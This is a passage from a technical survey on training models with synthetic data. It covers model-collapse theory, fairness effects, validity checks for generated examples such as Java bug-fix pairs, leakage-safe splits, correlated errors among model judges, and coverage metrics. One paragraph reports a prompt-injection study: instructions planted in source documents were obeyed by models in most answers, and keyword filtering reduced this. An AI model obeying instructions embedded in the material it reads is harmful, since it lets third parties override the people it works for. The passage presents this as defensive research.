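|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% case, sampled at temperature 0.7 | 10% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 5% case, with a filter that passes 30% of it and 92% of the rest | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) study a general model of loops in which a generative model is retrained on its own output. They prove that sampling at a low temperature almost always ends with one output dominating the dataset. They also found that a loop can instead end in random output.

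### Replacing, accumulating and mixing

Researchers have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about how dangerous these loops are. The best-known paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), reports that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear. The researchers observed this in large language models and two simpler kinds of generator. Wu and colleagues group the paper with studies of an extreme setting, where each round's data come entirely from the previous round's model.

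Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers seldom throw away their real data. They proved that, for linear models, the error stays bounded if each round's output is added to the real data instead of replacing it.

To see where the bound comes from in a simple case, suppose a developer wants to estimate an average, such as how many days tenants wait before asking for help. The first batch of data is real, and a model centred on the latest estimate generates each later batch. Each batch's average has a random error with variance 1.

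If each batch replaces the last, the new estimate is the old one plus a fresh error, so every round adds 1 to the variance. If the batches accumulate, the batch in round t makes up only 1/t of the pool. It moves the estimate by 1/t of its own error, which adds 1/t² to the variance. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Rounds | Replace | Accumulate | New real batch every round |
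|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Dey and Donoho (2024) found that the same constant applies to a wider class of models. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) derive it with almost no assumptions about the shape of the data, and they point out that a developer who ignored every batch after the first would keep the variance at 1. In this example, accumulation prevents a disaster but is still worse than not running the loop.

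Keeping the real data does not protect every kind of model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) construct families of distributions for which the first fit to n real examples is good, but a second fit to those examples plus n generated ones can collapse onto a very narrow range of values. The probability of this collapse does not shrink as n grows. These families are artificial, and the paper also proves that repeated generation and refitting stays accurate under further assumptions.

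*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving. The result holds without repeated generation, but it assumes that the synthetic data has a systematic error, for example because a biased model labelled it. If the true value is w, the synthetic data is centred on w + δ, and the synthetic share is p, then a fit to the mixture approaches w + pδ. However much data the developer adds, a squared error of p²δ² remains.

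Whether this matters depends on how much real data the developer has. Suppose one real example gives an estimate with variance 1, generated examples are equally noisy, and δ is 0.2. The expected squared error is 1/N with N real examples alone and 1/(2N) + 0.01 after adding N generated ones. Mixing therefore reduces the error from 0.050 to 0.035 with 20 real examples, but raises it from 0.005 to 0.0125 with 200. The break-even point is 50 real examples, or about 25 if generated examples make up 99% of the mixture, as they do at the advice service. With a synthetic share of 1%, the remaining error is no larger than the error from 250,000 real examples, which is too small for a developer short of data to notice.

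The three results are therefore compatible. Random errors pile up without limit under replacement but stay bounded under accumulation, because the real batch stays in the pool and each new batch has less influence. A systematic error doesn't average out under either method, however many examples the developer generates. The researchers also use "collapse" differently, to mean growing error in one case and a failure to keep improving in another. Wu and colleagues use it for an error much larger than the same amount of real data would give. The accumulating loop in the table falls further short of that standard every round.

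### How much real data a loop needs

The French news article *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* reported in June 2026 that a single authentic human example in a vast amount of artificial data is enough to prevent collapse. It describes research that Jangjoo and colleagues published in *Physical Review Letters* that year. Foffano's article for the physics institute ICTP, also titled *Lost in Retraining*, reports the same main result.

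The theory requires one real example in every round. In each round, the model produces M examples, the researchers add m examples from an outside source, and they fit the next model to all of them. With m = 1, a kind of message that has disappeared can return. If 5% of real messages are dictated, a dictated one arrives about every 20 rounds. But it is one message among perhaps 20,000, so dictated messages will often disappear again.

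Jangjoo and colleagues derive a formula for where the model ends up in the long run. Under maximum likelihood, the probability of finding it with particular parameters is proportional to

e^(−2m × D),

where D is the KL divergence of the model from the real distribution. This is about as precise as a single fit to 2m real examples, and M does not appear in it. One real example per round therefore gives the long-run accuracy of about two real examples, however many the model generates.

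The formula implies that the dictated messages' average share stays at 5%, but that their share is below 0.1% more than half the time. With 100 new real messages per round, the share would usually stay within about 1.5 percentage points of 5%, which is roughly the precision of a single sample of 200. So in this model, one example is enough to prevent permanent collapse, but not to keep the dataset usable.

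Jangjoo and colleagues also show that regularisation, which penalises extreme parameters, can prevent collapse without any outside data. The long-run distribution then depends only on the penalty, so the seed data no longer has any influence. In one of their examples, a model of counts with a penalty on large values, regularisation fails and every count goes to zero.

Amin and colleagues study loops in which a fixed share of each batch is synthetic, but the developer can't tell which examples are. When the goal is to estimate an average, a synthetic share below half does little harm, and the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Above half, the error shrinks more slowly. At a share of 75%, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 divides the error by about 10 instead of 100.

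Classification can be worse. Amin and colleagues consider a rare case that makes up 1/n of all examples. About 37% of the time, the first n real examples don't include it, and the first classifier may then label it wrongly. The case appears in later rounds, but the previous classifier supplies some of its labels and repeats the mistake. Ordinary training fits the majority label, so the mistake persists as long as wrong labels outnumber right ones.

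The balance between wrong and right labels moves like a random walk. If the classifier supplies a share α of the labels and α is above one half, the chance that wrong labels lead from the start and stay ahead is 2α − 1. That is 20% when the classifier supplies 60% of the labels and 80% when it supplies 90%. At the advice service, a classifier trained without any urgent messages from lodgers could keep labelling such messages as not urgent, even though staff labelled some of them correctly every month.

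Amin and colleagues propose learning from the labels that contradict the previous classifier. The classifier can't have produced these labels, so they must come from people. This method can drive the error to zero as long as less than 100% of the labels are synthetic. The proof assumes that human labels are always right and that the developer knows what share of the labels is synthetic. Recording whether a person or a classifier supplied each label would solve the problem more directly.

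Real data can also reach a model through other models. Wu and colleagues draw a network with an arrow from each data source to every model that trains on it. A model that learns only from generated data can stay accurate if its sources are stable, such as models that trained once on real data and then stopped changing. But a model can also collapse even if one of its sources is stable. In one example, a model learns from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on its own output, and the second model's growing error spreads to the first. A developer who combines datasets should therefore check whether any of them draws on a model that trains on its own output.

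### Training on real data last

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) compares training on a mix of real and synthetic data with a two-stage method that uses all the synthetic examples first and then all the real ones. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train neural networks and adjusts the model a little after each example or small batch.

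With mixed training, Li and Zou find the same remaining error as Dohmatob and colleagues, proportional to p²δ². This error disappears with two-stage training, because synthetic examples affect only the starting point of the second stage, and enough real examples will correct any error there. Larger models may have larger errors under mixed training, because they reproduce the difference between real and synthetic data more fully.

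The guarantee applies as the amount of real data grows, so it is seriously limited when seeds are scarce. Li and Zou's analysis implies that the second stage corrects errors in common features quickly and in rare ones slowly. Suppose each real message removes 2% of the remaining error for a common feature, such as the word "eviction", but only 0.05% for a typical speech-recognition mistake. After 200 real messages, about 2% of the generator's error remains for the common feature and 90% for the rare one. A developer who uses generation to fill a coverage gap is therefore likely to keep most of the generator's errors about that gap.

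Li and Zou also show that the first stage helps exactly when it brings the model closer to the truth than its starting point, counting only the errors that the available real examples can't remove afterwards. Their theory covers linear regression with a single pass through the data. Qraitem and colleagues' dog and bird classifiers also did best when trained on generated images first and real ones second, although the benefit there came from hiding the difference between real and generated images.

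Another approach is to verify the examples before each round. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) argues that scaling up with synthetic data requires verification. Verification adds outside information when the verifier has some, for example from running generated code to see whether it works. But a verifier that only rejects examples can't restore a missing case, and if it rejects one kind of case too often, the losses multiply as they did with the filter.

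Xie and Hu describe warning signs that a developer can monitor between rounds. The most frequent words become more probable, the number of distinct phrases falls, and performance on rare cases gets worse early. They suggest setting a threshold for each sign and returning to an earlier version when any sign crosses its threshold. They also mention watermarks, hidden signals in generated content that let developers filter it out of later training data.

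### Does fairness fail first?

In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot tracked models and their data over many generations and found that training on earlier models' outputs can reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups, even when the first dataset is unbiased. They also simulated a remedy that selects representative batches for training. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues replaced a growing share of the photographs in two collections with Stable Diffusion images. Bias did not rise uniformly, and on some tasks it fell.

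Proskurina and colleagues make the stronger claim that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of collapse appear, which they call "fairness collapse". They reached this conclusion after running the loop for five rounds in the study of biographies that supplied the one-round example of amplification.

Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that record each person's gender and occupation. They selected 27,752 biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions, and used them to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model then wrote a new set of the same size, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of each human biography (seeded) or by following three examples (few-shot).

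Each method had two versions. In the recursive version, each round continued training the previous round's model. In the restarted version, the previous round's model only generated the data, and each round of training started from the same earlier model.

To measure bias, the researchers asked each model to choose between the right profession and one fixed alternative for 19,600 human biographies that it had not trained on. For each profession, they calculated the equal-opportunity gap, which is the difference between the shares of men and women whose profession the model identified correctly. They then took the root mean square of these gaps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. MMLU is a broad exam of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25%.

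| | Perplexity | MMLU | Accuracy on professions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round on human text | 16.07 | 42.1% | 80.1% | 13.18 |
| Seeded, recursive, round 5 | 10.55 | 32.1% | 77.4% | 19.38 |
| Few-shot, recursive, round 5 | 11.30 | 24.6% | 71.7% | 13.45 |
| Seeded, restarted, round 5 | 15.64 | 39.1% | 78.0% | 17.92 |
| Few-shot, restarted, round 5 | 14.32 | 37.3% | 81.8% | 18.90 |
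| Four more rounds on human text | 12.01 | 34.6% | 74.3% | 12.57 |

The seeded recursive run is the study's main example because its gap grew by almost half while its perplexity improved. Most of the growth came from two professions. The gap for attorneys rose from 20 to 49 percentage points in favour of men, and the gap for nurses rose from 9 to 43 points in favour of women. The model more often misclassified female attorneys as paralegals and male nurses as physicians, which were the alternative labels.

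The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence that the model had not degraded, because Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training data. If the generated biographies become more uniform, they also become easier to predict, and perplexity falls even as the model gets worse at modeling human writing. Perplexity also fell when the model trained repeatedly on the same human text.

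MMLU scores do not clearly support the proposed order either. In the first round of the seeded recursive run, the gap rose by 2.7 points and MMLU fell by only 0.2, which fits the claim. But by round three, MMLU had lost 6.6 points of its eventual 10-point loss, while the gap was still 15.9. The gap increased most in round four, after much of the damage to general ability.

The last round of the run on human text involved as much total training as round four of the seeded recursive run, and the MMLU scores were almost the same, at 34.6% and 33.8%. Most of the MMLU decline therefore probably came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whoever wrote them. But the gap was 12.6 with human text and 20.4 with generated text, which is good evidence that the generated biographies widened it. Since MMLU barely differed between the two runs, it is a poor indicator of collapse in this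 experiment.

Results on other measures of bias are less clear. A score for how unevenly the model treats gendered stereotypes doubled in the seeded recursive run, from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether a model finds stereotyped sentences more probable, the preference for stereotypes rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round, then fell to 55.6% by the end, below where it started. The model also became worse at predicting men's biographies relative to women's, but that difference grew by nearly as much in the run on human text.

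A small gap between men and women can be a bad sign. In the few-shot recursive run, the gap peaked at 18.8 in round two and then fell almost to its starting level, while the MMLU score dropped to the level of guessing. The gap for attorneys shrank from 44 points to 0.2. A gap can shrink because the model no longer recognises a profession for either group, so developers should track accuracy for each group as well as the difference between them.

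Proskurina and colleagues report each run only once, without error bars, and some of the changes look like noise. For fashion models, the gap in the seeded recursive run went from 21 points in favour of women in round four to 24 points in favour of men in round five. Still, the gap rose in the first round of all four runs on generated text and stayed between 11 and 13 in the run on human text.

The restarted few-shot run best supports the warning, because its models did not accumulate damage from round to round. Accuracy on professions rose from 80.1% to 81.8%, while the gap rose from 13.2 to 18.9.

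## Checking that generated examples keep their intended meaning

Even a single round of generation can produce semantically invalid examples, which lack the property stated in their label or specification. When the tenants' advice service asks its generator for an urgent message and files the result as urgent, its only evidence that the message is urgent is that it asked for an urgent one.

Suppose one seed comes from a tenant who received an eviction notice this morning. Messages generated from it could fail in three ways:

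- The label no longer holds. In the new message the notice arrived last year, and the tenant has since found another flat.
- The label holds for the wrong reason. The new message barely mentions the notice but adds a smell of gas. It is urgent, but it teaches the classifier about gas leaks when the developer wanted more evictions.
- A surface cue gives the label away. Every urgent message opens with "Please help", so the classifier can learn the opening and ignore the rest.

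A reader who checks messages one at a time can catch a wrong label or a wrong reason. Surface cues are harder to spot this way because each message may be fine by itself.

Proebsting (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, measured how strong such cues can be. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing. On hypotheses written by three language models, such classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) looked for words that revealed the label, defined as those for which at least 80% of the hypotheses containing the word had the same label. One was the capitalized "There", which appeared mostly in hypotheses that followed from the premise. Classifiers trained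 on the generated hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, so the models seem to share some of these patterns.

A developer can run the same test on any generated set by training a small classifier on features that shouldn't matter. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) did this for responses graded from cold to warm. Using only seven features, such as word count and punctuation, the classifier sorted the responses into three classes with 65.6% accuracy. The paper suggests using such a test to decide whether to accept a dataset.

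*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) uses a verifier to check separately whether each generated example is correct for the task and whether it follows the change the generator was told to make. An example enters the training set only if it passes both checks, which is meant to exclude examples that are correct but don't make the requested change.

### A worked case: faults in Java programs

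For *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) needed examples of runtime exceptions, errors that can stop a Java program while it is running. A NullPointerException, for instance, occurs when the code tries to use an object that isn't there. Each example had to pair a faulty method (a small unit of a program) with the developer's repair.

Four public collections contained 3,202 real bugs, of which 938 failed with a suitable exception. Most of the repairs changed more than one method or didn't clearly address the exception, so only 170 pairs from 161 bugs remained. Of these, 87 involved a NullPointerException, while the rarest of the seven exception types had 8.

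Claude Opus 4.7 generated the new pairs. Each prompt contained one or two real pairs, with the developer's changes marked, and instructions to write a new pair with the same kind of mistake and repair but different code. A program then removed malformed pairs, near-copies and trivial repairs, leaving 4,900 candidates.

In an earlier attempt without real examples, only 36% of the pairs for one exception type, IllegalArgumentException, were valid. The invalid pairs were typically mislabeled, with the "faulty" method working and the "repaired" one throwing the exception. Eslamloo and Roy then forbade this in the prompt and switched off a filter, which raised validity to 58.7%, but 59 of the 62 invalid pairs still had the forbidden pattern. With real examples in the prompt, validity reached 81.1%, though some of that gain may come from replacing GPT-4o, the generator used in the earlier attempt.

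The validator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each candidate in two steps:

1. It located the fault. It had to name the expression in the changed code that throws the labelled exception, and an input that triggers it. If it found none, the pair was out.
2. It checked whether the same input still causes the exception at that place in the repaired method.

In one released pair, a method compares a recipient's priority with the text "HIGH" and throws an exception if the recipient has no priority. The repair reverses the comparison so that a missing priority no longer causes the exception. The method might still throw the same exception elsewhere, but that doesn't make the pair invalid.

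On the first pass, 4,112 candidates (83.9%) were valid. When only the repair was inadequate, the generator rewrote it once, and 163 of 168 rewritten pairs passed, bringing the valid total to 4,275. Passing is weak evidence of validity for those 163 pairs, because the generator had the validator's feedback and the same validator checked the rewrites. Those 163 pairs include 100 of the 405 for IllegalStateException, and Eslamloo and Roy flag that whole type as less reliable.

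The criterion was a response to low agreement in a blinded audit, in which two people with Java experience independently judged 170 generated pairs. They agreed on whether the faulty method could throw the exception in 91% of pairs, but on whether the repair had solved the problem in only 63%. Since one accepted 57% of the pairs and the other 28%, they would have agreed on about 47% by chance. Both had interpreted the question as asking whether the repaired method could throw the exception anywhere. When three model judges were given the narrower question about the changed code, each accepted between 83% and 86% of the same pairs, and any two of them agreed on at least 94%. Eslamloo and Roy report no second human audit with the narrower question, so the evidence for the accepted pairs comes from models and from running the code.

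For the execution check, GPT-5.5 wrote test programs for 500 released pairs without seeing the validator's explanations. A pair counted as confirmed if a concrete input made the faulty method throw the exception at the changed place but did not make the repaired method throw it. This confirmed 421 pairs, or 84.2%. The remaining 15.8% are unconfirmed but not necessarily invalid. For 60 of them, the model found no permissible input, usually because it would have had to make a stand-in for a missing part of the original program return an abnormal value. Results varied widely by exception type, with all 47 sampled pairs confirmed for one type but only 25 of 47 for IllegalStateException.

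### What the valid pairs still lacked

A pair can pass all these checks and still resemble real code poorly. When the real example had fewer than 15 statements, the generated method typically had the same number. Generated methods began to fall short when the real example had more than roughly 20 statements, and above 25 they typically had about 81% as many, even though most prompts gave a target length. The generator also left out code unrelated to the fault. For example, type conversions appeared 0.46 times per real NullPointerException method and 0.07 times per generated one. Only a comparison of whole collections can reveal these losses, because no single method is wrong for being short.

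Eslamloo and Roy also trained two classifiers, CodeBERT and CodeT5, on the generated pairs to pick which of two versions of a method was faulty. On the 170 real pairs, CodeBERT scored 70.4% and CodeT5 scored 74.8%. An untrained rule that treats the version with more tokens as the repaired one scored 84.7%, because most repairs add something, such as a check for a missing value.

On the 36 pairs where the repair added no tokens, the two classifiers' accuracy fell to 54.2% and 50.0%, about the same as guessing. GPT-5.5 still identified 94.4% correctly without any training on the generated pairs. The methods therefore contain evidence besides added tokens, and the trained classifiers had mostly failed to learn it.

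Real repairs are also longer, so removing this length cue from the generated pairs would make them less realistic. It makes more sense to report the rule's score next to the classifier's and to test the classifier separately on the cases where the rule fails.

### Splitting by provenance

A generated example can inherit structure and wording from its seed. If the example is in the training data and the seed is in the test data, a classifier can score well by recognising the resemblance.

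Eslamloo and Roy measured this effect on a harder task, in which the classifier sees a single method and decides whether it is the faulty or the repaired version. When the training data contained no examples generated from the test bugs, seven classifiers trained on generated pairs had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on real pairs gave about 0.64. Adding examples generated from the test bugs raised the AUC of one of the seven, a random forest, from below 0.6 to 0.83. Copied seeds didn't cause the increase, since even the closest generated method shared less than half of its five-token sequences with its seed. The larger training set didn't cause it either, since the AUC was still 0.81 with 2,720 pairs.

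The remedy is to split the data by provenance:

1. Group the real examples by origin, so that all methods from one bug, or all messages from one tenant, stay together.
2. Divide the groups into, say, five parts.
3. Hold out one part for testing, and delete every generated example that has even one seed in it.
4. Train on what is left, test on the held-out real examples, and repeat for the other parts.

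If each generated example has two seeds, holding out a fifth of the seeds leaves about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the generated examples. In this study, where some pairs had only one seed, 61% to 78% remained.

If there is no record of which seed each example came from, the developer has to split the seeds first and then generate from the training seeds only, as *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) recommends. The paper warns that deleting exact duplicates is not enough, because two patients' records may differ by only one or two symptoms. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the general rule that each source record should be grouped with all its derivatives before splitting. Neither approach prevents leakage from a pretrained generator's own training data, which may have included the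 test bugs.

How examples should be grouped depends on what the developer wants to claim. *Lev-3B* (2026) describes a small model that reads computer logs for signs of attack. Adding synthetic examples raised its accuracy by 4.5 points on types of log that appeared in its training data, but lowered it by 0.5 points on a test set built from 18 types that did not. These were single runs with different amounts of training, so the gain may not come from the synthetic examples alone. Still, a team that tested only on familiar types would have expected an improvement that did not appear on new ones.

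### Questions that the source cannot answer

Some developers use documents as seeds. A language model writes questions about a passage and answers them from the same text, and another model trains on the results. A question is grounded if it depends on something in the passage.

In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) tested this on an artificial table with 60 rows and 10 columns. Qwen3-32B wrote 5,000 questions from each of five types of prompt, and also judged whether the questions were grounded.

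| What the prompt asked for | Cells covered, out of 600 | Judged questions without support |
|---|---|---|
| A factual question | 504 | 0.5% |
| A request to summarise part of the text | 385 | 47.8% |
| A request to restructure part of the text | 187 | 62.9% |
| A question about a practical use | 19 | 56.4% |
| A creative conversation opener | 0 | 90.4% |

Developers often mix prompt types for variety, but an equal mix of all five here would have left about half the questions without support. The restructuring prompts also repeatedly produced questions about the same three columns.

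The factual prompts were much better, with 99.5% of judged questions grounded, but they still didn't cover the table evenly. The questions missed 96 cells, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if each of 5,000 questions had asked about one cell chosen at random.

A bare table is a hard case for prompts that ask for summaries or conversation, and the result might differ for ordinary prose. The same model also wrote and judged the questions. GPT-5.5 helped check a sample of its judgements, but that would not catch mistakes that both models make.

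A grounded question can still get an invalid answer if the model follows instructions contained in the document. When Alimaskina and colleagues inserted such instructions, for example a rule to reply with a fixed refusal, six models followed them in 88% of their answers on average. Those answers would then have become training data. Using a list of keywords and patterns to remove suspicious passages cut that rate to 13% and kept nearly all of the ordinary text.

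Choosing the target of each question in advance also helps. The researchers scattered leftover web markup through a set of medical records, and on average 52.6% of the generated questions were about the markup. When they assigned each question to a particular sentence, the share fell to 17.4%.

### What each check can miss

Running a program tests what it does, but only on the inputs that somebody thought of. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had programmers review model-written tests for 300 generated Python solutions. Only 21% of the tests were correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but left cases out, so a faulty solution could pass. Of the solutions that failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts, so filtering with the generated tests probably discarded many good examples.

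Stricter filtering made this worse. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one improved the model trained on the remaining solutions by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered its performance and removed a disproportionate share of the harder problems. Checking was still worthwhile, because when Gureja and colleagues kept the problems the same, training on solutions that passed gave results 3 points better than training on solutions that failed.

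Rules take little compute and treat every example alike. They work well for checking format, length and copying, but they don't detect meaning. For example, a rule that accepts any message containing "eviction" also accepts "this is not about an eviction".

Model judges check meaning and are now a common filter. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), the judge GLM-5.2 rejected 1,542 of 4,413 generated records of AI agents at work. To test the judge, the researchers compared it with GPT-6 Sol on 100 records. The two agreed on 91%, which shows that the result doesn't depend much on which of them is used, but both could be wrong about the same records.

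Some projects have the generator check its own examples. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the generator solves its own question again in a fresh context, then once more after paraphrasing it, and the answer must stay the same. This catches one-off errors and ambiguous wording, but it misses facts the generator has wrong, because the generator will give the same wrong answer each time.

A judge related to the generator may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated messages have the wrong label, and a judge assesses 90% of all messages correctly. If its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, it passes 10 wrongly labeled messages and 810 correctly labeled ones, so 1.2% of the messages it passes are wrong. If 60 of its 100 mistakes fall on wrongly labeled messages, it passes 60 of those and 860 correctly labeled ones, so 6.5% are wrong.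 Both judges are equally accurate, and the related one appears to lose less data because it rejects 80 messages instead of 180.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of overlap across many models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was larger between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

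Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested how a judge's relationship to the generator affects its verdicts. They trained small models on the output of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 and had judges compare the results. When each generator also acted as judge, it gave the model trained on its output a win rate 23.6% above the average of the two judges' figures. The excess was 8.9% with judges from the same series as the generators and 2.8% with older models from the same families. One pair of generators, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, showed almost no such bias, so developers should measure it instead of assuming it has a fixed size.

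Adding judges provides less independent evidence than their number suggests, because judges often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a group is equivalent to by dividing the number of judges by the design effect, the survey correction for similar cases. Here, ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. The main group of ten judges was five small open models, each prompted in two different ways. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4. Combining strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, although the three leading models still had the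 most accurate majority vote. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find out which mistakes the judges share.

Those trusted labels usually have to come from people, who should work without seeing each other's answers or the model's. People are slow, and they can answer a different question from the one the developer intended, as happened in the Java audit. It helps to have two people judge 20 or 30 examples and discuss their disagreements before the audit starts.

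### How many examples to check

If a share p of the generated examples is invalid, an audit of n random examples finds no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. The same formula gives the chance that n seeds miss a rare group. When n is 100 and p is about 3%, this probability is about 5%, so an audit of 100 examples with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of about 3%, or 600 bad messages in a set of 20,000. The table gives the highest error rate consistent with each audit result at the 95% confidence level.

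| Examples checked | No errors found | One error found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

These limits assume that the auditors notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.7% even when an audit of 100 examples finds none.

The limits also apply only to the set as a whole. Suppose the advice service checks 300 of its 20,000 messages and finds no errors. Dictated messages make up 1% of the set, so the sample contains about three, and three correct messages are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% among dictated messages. Each rare group therefore needs its own sample, of roughly 100 messages for a limit of about 3%. Even the perfect result for 47 Java pairs of one type is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.6%, by the slightly more cautious method that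 Eslamloo and Roy use.

All 200 dictated messages come from the same 10 seeds, so a misunderstanding of one seed may affect every message generated from it. The auditors should check 10 messages from each seed instead of 100 chosen at random. If errors are strongly correlated among messages from the same seed (ρ = 0.5), those 100 messages still count as only about 18 independent ones, and finding no errors would not rule out an error rate of around 15%.

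The auditors should also read a sample of the rejected messages from each group. If half of the rejected dictated messages are valid, the filter is creating a coverage gap that an audit of the accepted messages would miss.

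## Measuring coverage and the effect on real data

A set of messages can be unrepresentative even if every message in it is valid. Suppose 2% of the people who write to the tenants' advice service live on rented houseboats, and the generator never writes about houseboats. Reading the generated messages one by one won't reveal the gap, so the developer has to compare the whole set with real messages that the generator never received.

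Most comparisons begin with a pretrained network that turns each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar examples lie close together. A difference the network doesn't capture won't show up in any measure built on its embeddings. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) tried three networks on brain scans. A score based on the network behind FID separated real scans from generated ones with an AUC of 0.555, hardly better than guessing, while one based on a network trained on radiology images reached 0.819.

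### Distances between whole sets

The Fréchet distance, or FID, treats each set of embeddings as a bell-shaped cloud and compares the two clouds. *Heavy-Tailed Class-Conditional Priors for Long-Tailed Generative Modeling* (2025) gives the formula:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

Here μ is the average embedding of the real (r) or generated (g) set, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. FID rises when the generated set's average or covariance differs from the real set's, but it doesn't measure any other difference between them. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until their mean and covariance matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, which is better (lower) than the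 58.6 for 512 real photographs held out from the reference set. FID was also a poor guide to which generated images helped with the pet breeds.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the generated points would have to move to match the real ones. It responds to any difference between the sets, but a small group contributes little to the average. Proskurina and colleagues used a version that squares the distances, and chose the generation settings that best balanced it with variety of vocabulary. Training on the resulting biographies still widened the gap between men and women.

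### Measures based on neighbours

Another family of measures is based on a ball around each example, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. The four best-known are as follows, for N real and M generated examples.

| Measure | Formula | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | generated examples inside at least one real ball / M | A real outlier has a huge ball, which accepts poor examples |
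| Recall | real examples inside at least one generated ball / N | A generated outlier has a huge ball, which takes in real examples unlike it |
| Density | number of real balls each generated example is in, added up / (k × M) | Examples in crowded regions can make up for bad ones, and the score can exceed 1 |
| Coverage | real balls containing at least one generated example / N | One generated example can cover many real ones |

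Precision and density measure realism, so a generator can score well on both while leaving out whole groups. Recall and coverage are meant to detect missing groups. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced density and coverage because outliers distorted precision and recall.

Recall can even move in the wrong direction. When Nishankar and colleagues deleted 80% of a set of generated scans, recall rose from 8.6% to 30.8%, because the remaining scans were further apart, which made the balls around them larger. Coverage fell from 38.4% to 15.2%, as it should. They call this a test of mode dropping, but they deleted scans at random, so it shows how the measures respond to fewer examples and gives little evidence of how they respond to missing kinds of scan.

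Coverage scores tend to be too high. Suppose ten real dictated messages lie close together and the generator produces one message in the middle of them. That message may fall inside all ten balls, giving full coverage of a group that has lost 90% of its share. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) scores each real example by the number of generated examples in its ball divided by k, capped at 1, and then rescales the average. *CADMA* (2026) instead pairs each real example with a different generated one nearby, so the single message would cover only one of the ten. In one of that paper's tests, six of seven groups gradually lost their members to the seventh. Ordinary coverage had an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.025 for the version by Salvy and colleagues and 0.019 for the pairing method.

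### A vanished group

Suppose each message's embedding is a single number. Ordinary messages spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the 2% about houseboats cluster tightly around 4. Set A reproduces the ordinary messages perfectly but has none about houseboats. Set B has the right share of houseboat messages, but its ordinary messages are all 0.2 too high. For one-number embeddings, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The coverage figures assume 1,000 real and 1,000 generated messages, with k = 5.

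| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Coverage, all messages | 95% | 96% |
| Coverage, houseboat messages | 0% | over 95% |

The set that lost the group scores better on both distances. It scores only slightly worse on overall coverage, because losing a 2% group can lower overall coverage by only about two points. Coverage by group makes the loss obvious, but measuring it requires real messages that someone has identified as houseboat messages.

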